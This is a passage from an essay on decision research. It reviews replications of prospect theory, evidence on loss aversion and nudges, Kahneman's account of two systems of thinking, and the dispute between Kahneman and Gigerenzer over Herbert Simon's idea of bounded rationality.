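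So a procedure much closer to Simon's can produce these choices without a weighted sum. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos (2023), in *Ecological rationality and economics*, count the lack of process models among the main weaknesses of Kahneman and Tversky's program. But the priority heuristic also has problems as a process model. In 2008 Eric Johnson and colleagues recorded the order in which people looked up payoffs and probabilities before choosing, and it did not match the heuristic's steps.

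### Replications and the common-ratio effect

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020), Ruggeri and colleagues gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums of money to local incomes. The 1979 argument rests on contrasts between pairs of problems, and 12 of 13 contrasts replicated in the pooled data. Most effects were smaller than in 1979, and the reflection effect was the least reliable.

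They also calculated that prospect theory could account for 91 percent of choices. But they counted every choice consistent with expected utility theory as consistent with prospect theory too, which makes the figure less impressive. In a pair of problems like those with the sure 3,000 and the 25 percent chance of 3,000, a person choosing by coin flip would fit prospect theory three times out of four.

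In the replication of the common-ratio effect, only 51 percent chose the 20 percent chance of 4,000, compared with 65 percent in 1979. The contrast with the choice involving a sure 3,000 still replicated, but random error could now explain it. Dividing all the probabilities by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so a person who prefers the 3,000 option will choose the other by mistake more often. Such errors can push a majority toward an even split but cannot reverse it, so they could explain the 51 percent but not the original 65 percent.

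The effect also depends on how researchers design the test. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalyzed 143 versions of the experiment and found the usual effect in 59 percent, no effect in 30 percent and the reverse in about 10 percent. Large hypothetical prizes and plainly stated probabilities, both present in the 1979 problems, made the usual effect more likely.

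In 2024 Christina McGranaghan and colleagues tried to remove the influence of random error by asking 900 people to value gambles instead of choosing between them. They found no systematic common-ratio preference. But *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that valuations can also mislead. If people's weighting of probabilities varies randomly around the true values, one of the tests used on the valuations was biased against the effect in 10 of 15 cases. The common-ratio effect appears often in choices, but how much of it reflects a stable preference is unsettled.

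### Is loss aversion real?

The replication provides little evidence on loss aversion, because none of its gambles combined a possible gain with a possible loss. The 1979 paper had little either. Kahneman and Tversky simply observed that most people dislike an even chance of winning or losing the same amount. In 1992 they measured loss aversion and found that the median student required a possible gain of $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100.

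Alexander Brown and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh on average 1.96 times as much as gains, close to the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992.

In 2015 Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart found that measured loss aversion depends on the range of gains and losses participants see during an experiment. When the largest possible gains were twice the largest possible losses, as in many loss-aversion studies, participants appeared loss averse. When the ranges were equal, loss aversion disappeared, and when the losses ran higher, it reversed. An average of published estimates therefore partly reflects the gambles researchers chose to offer.

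### Prediction and complexity

If prospect theory is only meant to describe choices, it should predict new ones. Gigerenzer argues that models with as many adjustable parameters as prospect theory can fit existing data well and still predict poorly. He cites a 2014 review by the economist Daniel Friedman and colleagues of 50 years of evidence on utility functions, including prospect theory's value function. They rated the functions' power to predict new data as "in the poor-to-nonexistent range".

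Prospect theory does much better on a narrower task. Drew Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) used it to predict how people value simple two-outcome gambles, and it captured nearly all of the variation in held-out data that any model could have predicted. The theory seems to predict well for gambles like those it was built on, but that doesn't guarantee it will do so for decisions about insurance or shares, where people aren't given a list of outcomes and probabilities.

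A more recent dispute over why people choose this way bears directly on Simon's work. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman denied that the effort of thinking could explain the departures from expected utility theory. They cited an experiment in Beijing in which students could earn about three times their normal monthly income, yet still valued a 5 percent chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

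In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether the patterns in prospect theory depend on risk by removing it. Some tasks involved a lottery, such as a 10 percent chance of $25. Others involved a "mirror" of it, a guaranteed payment of 10 percent of $25, or $2.50. People valued the two almost identically, overvaluing small percentages even when nothing was uncertain. Oprea concluded that much of the behavior behind prospect theory comes from mistakes in handling complex information. If so, the theory describes the limits on computation that Simon emphasized more than it describes people's attitudes to risk.

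Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on Oprea's paper, attributed the result to confusion. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions, and among the rest the median valuation of the mirrors no longer showed the pattern. Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu*, answered that the mean valuation in that smaller group still showed it. A minority who make large errors can pull the mean away from the median, so the reply does not show that the typical person who understood the task misvalued a sure payment. But the comment's analysis drops most of the sample, and the people who find a task confusing are the ones a theory of limited computation is about.

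*The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation of Probabilities* (2025) traces the weights to a different limit, the precision with which the mind represents probabilities. In this model, people represent probabilities near 0 and 1 more precisely than those in the middle, and combine these imprecise representations with prior expectations. The model fitted 187,150 choices by 153 people substantially better than a version with equal precision everywhere. It suggests how the weights could result from a limited mind making the best estimates it can, though a good fit to choices is only indirect evidence of mental processes.

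### From Thaler to nudges

Prospect theory entered economics largely through the American economist Richard Thaler. In *Toward a Positive Theory of Consumer Choice* (1980), he used the theory to explain consumer behavior that standard theory could not. One of his examples was a man who had bought wine for about $5 a bottle and later refused to sell it for $100, although he had never paid more than $35 for a bottle. Thaler called this the endowment effect. Selling the wine counts as a loss and buying it as a gain, so a loss-averse owner asks more for a bottle than he would pay for one.

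In 1990 Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler tested the idea with coffee mugs. Students who had just received a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while others would pay only $2.87 to buy one. A third group could choose between a mug and cash, and took the mug only if the cash was below $3.12. The choosers and sellers faced the same final outcomes, a mug or money, so the difference between their prices came from ownership.

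Some experiments have found little or no endowment effect. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler (2005) gave participants anonymity, training and paid practice, and found no reliable gap between buying and selling prices for mugs. John List (2003) found little sign of the effect among experienced traders of sports memorabilia. Some of the gap may therefore reflect misunderstanding or inexperience, which loss aversion alone would not predict.

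By then, many economists had accepted the broader approach. Kahneman received the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, six years after Tversky's death. He shared it with Vernon Smith, an experimental economist. Ortmann and Spiliopoulos recount that Smith had argued in 1991 that experiments increasingly supported rational models. Thaler received the prize in 2017.

Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the research into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how a choice is presented without forbidding any option or significantly changing financial incentives. The British government set up a team to design nudges, and President Obama put Sunstein in charge of reviewing federal regulations.

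A savings plan by Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi shows how a nudge can use loss aversion. Employees agree in advance to put part of each future pay raise into their pension, so their take-home pay never falls. At the first company to try it, participants' savings rate rose from 3.5 to 13.6 percent of pay in 40 months. But these employees had volunteered, so the rise does not cleanly measure the plan's effect. Many other nudges, such as reminders, draw little on prospect theory, so their success or failure does not test it.

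Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 440 estimates of nudges' effects and found an average of 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly substantial effect. They also found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for this bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from zero to 0.14. The interventions varied widely, so some may work despite the low average, and the correction depends on statistical assumptions about the missing studies.

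Estimates from field trials are much less subject to publication bias when researchers can see all the results, published or not. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos (2022) obtained the full records of two American nudge units, with 126 trials covering 23 million people. The nudges raised the share of people who did what the units wanted, such as getting a vaccination, by an average of 1.4 percentage points. In trials published in academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

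Even defaults, often considered the strongest nudges, can lose much of their effect over time. James Choi and colleagues (2024) followed nine American pension plans and accounted for employees changing jobs and withdrawing their savings. Automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6 percent of income. Automatic increases in contributions, which developed from Thaler and Benartzi's plan, added 0.3 percent, and only 40 percent of the employees assigned to them accepted the first increase.

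## Kahneman's later account, Thinking, Fast and Slow, and the dispute over Simon's legacy

Kahneman first called his research a map of bounded rationality more than thirty years after he and Tversky began it. They did not cite Simon in their 1974 *Science* paper or in their 1972 and 1973 papers on representativeness, prediction and availability.

In his Nobel lecture of December 1978, Simon credited Kahneman and Tversky with some of the "most dramatic and convincing empirical refutations" of expected utility theory. They acknowledged him in 1982, in the preface to an anthology of the program's work that they edited with Paul Slovic. The editors traced their approach partly to earlier research on heuristics, for which Simon had "offered a program" and Jerome Bruner an example. They gave equal credit to Paul Meehl's work on clinical prediction and Ward Edwards's on subjective probability. In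 1987 Tversky and Kahneman went a little further and called their results consistent with Simon's conception of bounded rationality, as Fiori points out in *Forms of Bounded Rationality* (2011).

The larger claims came with Kahneman's Nobel prize. Kahneman (2002) began the published lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, with the term "bounded rationality" but did not name Simon there. In the revision for economists, also titled *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2003) credited Simon in the first paragraph. He described the research with Tversky as an attempt "to obtain a map of bounded rationality" by exploring the biases that separate people's beliefs and choices from the optimal ones in rational-agent models. In a version for psychologists, quoted by Katsikopoulos and Lan (2011) in *Herbert Simon’s spell on judgment and decision making*, Kahneman wrote that he and Tversky explored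 a territory that Simon "had defined and named".

Citations are a poor measure of influence, and Kahneman also wrote in 2003 that most of the ideas he and Tversky started with in 1969 had been in Simon's mind much earlier. But he called the rational-agent model "the main source of our null hypotheses", the assumptions that an experiment tries to reject. He and Tversky started from what a perfectly rational person would answer and recorded how people departed from it, whereas Simon started from what a person can find out and work out.

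### Answering an easier question

Economists often complained that psychologists offered lists of errors but no alternative to the rational agent. Kahneman thought the complaint was partly justified, and in his later work he tried to explain the errors with a few general ideas about how the mind works.

Kahneman divided thinking into two kinds, using labels that Keith Stanovich and Richard West had proposed in 2000. System 1 is fast, automatic and effortless, and works by association. System 2 is slow and effortful, handles one thing at a time, and can follow rules. Effort is the practical test for telling them apart, because two effortful tasks disrupt each other. If people do worse at a problem while holding a string of digits in mind, solving it probably requires System 2.

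System 1's output depends on accessibility, the ease with which a thought comes to mind. People who look at a set of lines immediately get an impression of their average length but have to work out the total. Kahneman thought intuition resembled perception in this respect. An intuitive judgment arrives as an impression, without any sense of the alternatives, much as a person sees an ambiguous figure in only one way at a time.

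In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick redefined heuristics in terms of accessibility. When people find it hard to judge one attribute of something, they unknowingly judge another that comes to mind more easily, a process Kahneman and Frederick called attribute substitution. In the Tom W. study, students asked to judge probability judged similarity instead. Anchoring, the best replicated of the three heuristics from 1974, does not fit the new definition, because an anchor changes the estimate of the original attribute without substituting another.

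The definition covers judgments that have nothing to do with probability. In a 1993 survey, separate groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. Kahneman argued that people were pricing their feelings about the image of a single dying bird, which doesn't change with the number of birds.

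Another of Kahneman's examples is weaker. Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. By Kahneman's account, the answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when the dating question came first, as if the students had then judged their happiness by their love lives. But Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi combined many such studies in 2005 and found that the order of the questions usually makes little difference.

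Frederick's bat-and-ball problem became the standard illustration of the two systems. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. Forty-seven of 93 Princeton students and 164 of 293 University of Michigan students gave a wrong answer. Kahneman concluded that these students had not checked their answers, and that System 2 normally monitors System 1 very lightly.

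Later experiments complicate this explanation. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys (2019) had people answer quickly while remembering a pattern, then let them think again. Many of those who ended with the right answer had already given it the first time, so they had not needed slow thinking to correct a faulty intuition. In 2023 Andrew Meyer and Frederick himself reported 59 studies with more than 72,000 participants. Many people kept the wrong answer even when confronted with simple arithmetic that contradicted it, so a failure to check cannot fully explain the errors.

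Still, the problem shows how far Kahneman had moved from Simon's typical case. Simon's chess player cannot examine 10²⁴ continuations, but the Princeton students could have found their mistake with one addition. Kahneman wrote that people's behavior depends less on their ability to compute than on whatever is in view when they act. Simon thought the main limits were on search and computation, while in Kahneman's account people often do not use the computing power they have.

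Kahneman was closer to Simon on framing, the effect of wording on choice. In a problem from 1981, a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72 percent took the certain option. A second group read the same options described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, and 78 percent took the gamble. To be immune to wording, a person would have to translate every description into some standard form before choosing. Similarly, nobody can see that 137 × 24 equals 3,288 without calculating. Kahneman concluded, as Simon could have, that no finite mind could meet this requirement in general.

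The 1981 result is less certainly an error. Kahneman's evidence is that people who see both versions almost always agree that the same program should be chosen. But Gigerenzer cites research by Craig McKenzie, Anton Kühberger and others on what a listener can reasonably infer from a speaker's choice of words. The certain option also mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not what happens to the other 400. Kühberger found in 1995 that the effect disappeared when the options were fully described.

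### Thinking, Fast and Slow

Kahneman presented this account to general readers in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), which had sold more than a million copies by 2012. He reprinted the 1974 paper as an appendix. He wrote about the two systems as if they were characters with habits and abilities, but warned that they were fictitious and did not correspond to two parts of the brain. He summarized accessibility as "what you see is all there is", the tendency to build a confident story from whatever information is at hand and ignore what is missing.

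The book takes its account of expert intuition from Simon, who had defined intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. The best-known evidence is a 1973 experiment by William Chase and Simon. After looking for five seconds at a position from a real game, a chess master could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. His advantage came from patterns he had met before, not from a better general memory.

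Fiori sees a deep difference between Simon and Kahneman on intuition. For Simon, intuition and deliberate problem solving use the same mechanism, the processing of stored information, and intuition merely skips the search. Kahneman treated intuition and reasoning as alternative ways of thinking. The contrast is real but easy to overstate, because in 2003 Kahneman already used the chess master as an example of skilled intuition and described accessibility as a continuum along which practice can move a task from effortful to effortless. Simon's theory of recognition does not explain the intuitions of people with no relevant experience, and for those Kahneman relied on attribute substitution.

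Kahneman worked with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the experts Kahneman distrusted, to determine when intuition deserves trust. Klein had found that experienced fire commanders rarely compare options. They take the first course of action that comes to mind if they see no serious problem with it, which is close to satisficing. In 2009 the two agreed that intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains regular cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Firefighters can meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events generally cannot. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that the intuition is sound. Because the first condition concerns the environment, Kahneman was by 2009 using both blades of Simon's scissors, the mind and its environment, at least for experts.

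In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman wrote that he often cringed when people credited him and Tversky with showing that human choices are irrational, because the two had shown only that the rational-agent model describes people badly. He thought "irrational" suggested impulsiveness and a stubborn resistance to argument. Economists and decision theorists define rationality as logical coherence, and he called this definition impossibly restrictive because a finite mind cannot satisfy it. He still thought people often need help to make better decisions.

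Gigerenzer quotes harsher language from Tversky and Kahneman's 1971 paper, including "indefensible" and "ludicrous". But that paper was about researchers' faith in small samples, so these words are poor evidence of what Tversky and Kahneman thought about people in general.

The weakest part of the book is a chapter on priming, the idea that a word or image can influence a person's later behavior without the person noticing. In a 1996 study, John Bargh and colleagues had students make sentences from words associated with old age, and reported that the students then walked more slowly down the corridor. Each of the two experiments had 30 students. Kahneman told his readers that "disbelief is not an option". A few months later, Stéphane Doyen and colleagues published a replication with 120 participants and automatic timing, and found no slowing. They did find slowing in a second experiment,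 but only when the experimenters expected it.

Kahneman reacted faster than most of the field. In 2012 he wrote an open letter urging priming researchers to stop denying the problem and replicate one another's work. In 2017, after the Replication Index blog published a critical analysis of the chapter, he conceded in a comment that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He and Tversky had warned psychologists against this mistake in their first paper together. The failed replications remove some of the most striking evidence that System 1 governs behavior outside awareness. They do not affect the judgment problems of the 1970s or prospect theory, which rest on different experiments.

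### Who inherited bounded rationality?

Simon praised Kahneman and Tversky's work in 1978 to help answer Friedman's "as if" argument, since their subjects did not even behave as if they were maximizing expected utility. This supported his case against the classical theory. In 1991 Thaler treated their work as part of Simon's theory, writing that systematic differences between normative models and actual behavior occur because of what Simon had called bounded rationality.

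But Simon did not regard such experiments as a theory of bounded rationality. In the same lecture he called the evidence "largely negative", because it showed what people do not do, and contrasted it with research on how people solve problems. In 1985 he wrote that "bounded rationality is not irrationality".

Simon and Kahneman also described the relation between norms and behavior differently. Simon argued that if people are as rational as their information and computing power allow, theories of how they decide and of how they should decide will be closely related. Kahneman found "a profound incompatibility" between intuitive thinking and the normative standards for beliefs and preferences. Both statements can be true, because Simon meant a standard adjusted to the person's limits, while Kahneman meant one that ignores them.

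Gigerenzer's main objection is to this choice of standard. In his 2024 memoir, published eight months after Kahneman's death, he writes that two groups took over Simon's term "bounded rationality". Some economists used it for optimization that takes the costs of search into account, and researchers in the heuristics-and-biases program used it for irrationality. In response, he introduced the term "ecological rationality" for the view that a heuristic is rational to the degree that it fits the environment in which it is used. The memoir is one side's account of the dispute, and Gigerenzer calls himself "a contestant, not an observer".

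His argument about the norm relies on Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory its standard form for subjective probabilities in 1954. Savage thought the theory applied only to "small worlds," in which a person knows every possible state of the world and every consequence of her actions. A lottery is a small world, but starting a business is not. Even a well-defined problem may have too many possible solutions to check. A traveler who wants the shortest round trip through n towns has (n − 1)!/2 routes to compare, which is 181,440 for ten towns and about 4 × 10⁸¹ for 61. The second number is larger than the estimated number of atoms in the universe, so it makes little sense to call her biased for not finding the shortest route.

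This is Simon's point, and a good one, but it weakens the original experiments less than Gigerenzer suggests. The hospital problem and the 1979 gambles are small worlds, with stated options and probabilities that are either given or easy to calculate. The argument is a stronger objection to applying the results to business, investment and politics, where nobody can list all the possible outcomes.

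He also argues that Kahneman and Tversky took the environment out of their experiments. In a 1966 study of how people learn probabilities, Tversky and Ward Edwards gave each of 24 participants 1,000 trials on a device. The later studies mostly used short written problems that took a few minutes and gave no chance to learn. People judge odds they have experienced differently from odds they have only read about, so a bias found with written problems need not appear when people learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein likewise treat the chance to learn as a condition for good intuition.

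In his own program, Gigerenzer looks for environments in which simple rules succeed. Katsikopoulos and Lan describe a study of the Wimbledon tennis tournament in which picking the player whom more laypeople recognized predicted winners about as accurately as the official rankings did. This presumably works because successful players get into the news, and it would fail where the better-known player is not the better one. Katsikopoulos and Lan note that rules based on recognition do not always perform well and suggest combining them with other methods, for example by using recognition in the early rounds and rankings later.

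The two sides also disagree about whether biases do people any harm. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A might in theory keep paying to trade one for another, only to end up with what they started with. Gigerenzer and two colleagues examined over 100 studies that reported such preferences and found no evidence that anyone had lost money this way. But few experiments look for such losses, so the failure to find them is not strong evidence that they don't occur. Kahneman's best example on the other side is car insurance. Drivers in Pennsylvania got the full right to sue unless they declined it, and 79 percent had it. In New Jersey they had to ask for it, and 30 percent did. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein estimated that Pennsylvanians spent $450 million a year on coverage they would not have bought under New Jersey's rule. That spending is a loss only if drivers' choices under New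 Jersey's rule are closer to what they really want, which the comparison cannot show.

Gigerenzer's claim to Simon's legacy also has weaknesses. Fiori argues that he too departs from Simon, because he explains intuition as an unconscious capacity shaped by evolution, while Simon was mainly concerned with deliberate, conscious problem solving. Simon praised the work of both Kahneman and Gigerenzer, so his approval does not settle the dispute. If Petracca (2024) is right that Simon's texts contain several versions of bounded rationality, they do not settle it either.

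In 2002 the philosophers Richard Samuels, Stephen Stich and Michael Bishop argued that what they called the "rationality wars" were mostly rhetoric. In their view, one side stressed the problems people get wrong and the other the problems people get right, but both could accept the same findings. Gigerenzer replies that they mistook a dispute about what counts as good reasoning for one about how often people reason well. He is right that the findings alone cannot settle which standard applies. But the philosophers' view fits a good part of the evidence. For example, both sides accept that far fewer people make the Linda error when the question is about frequencies, and they can do so without giving up their standards.
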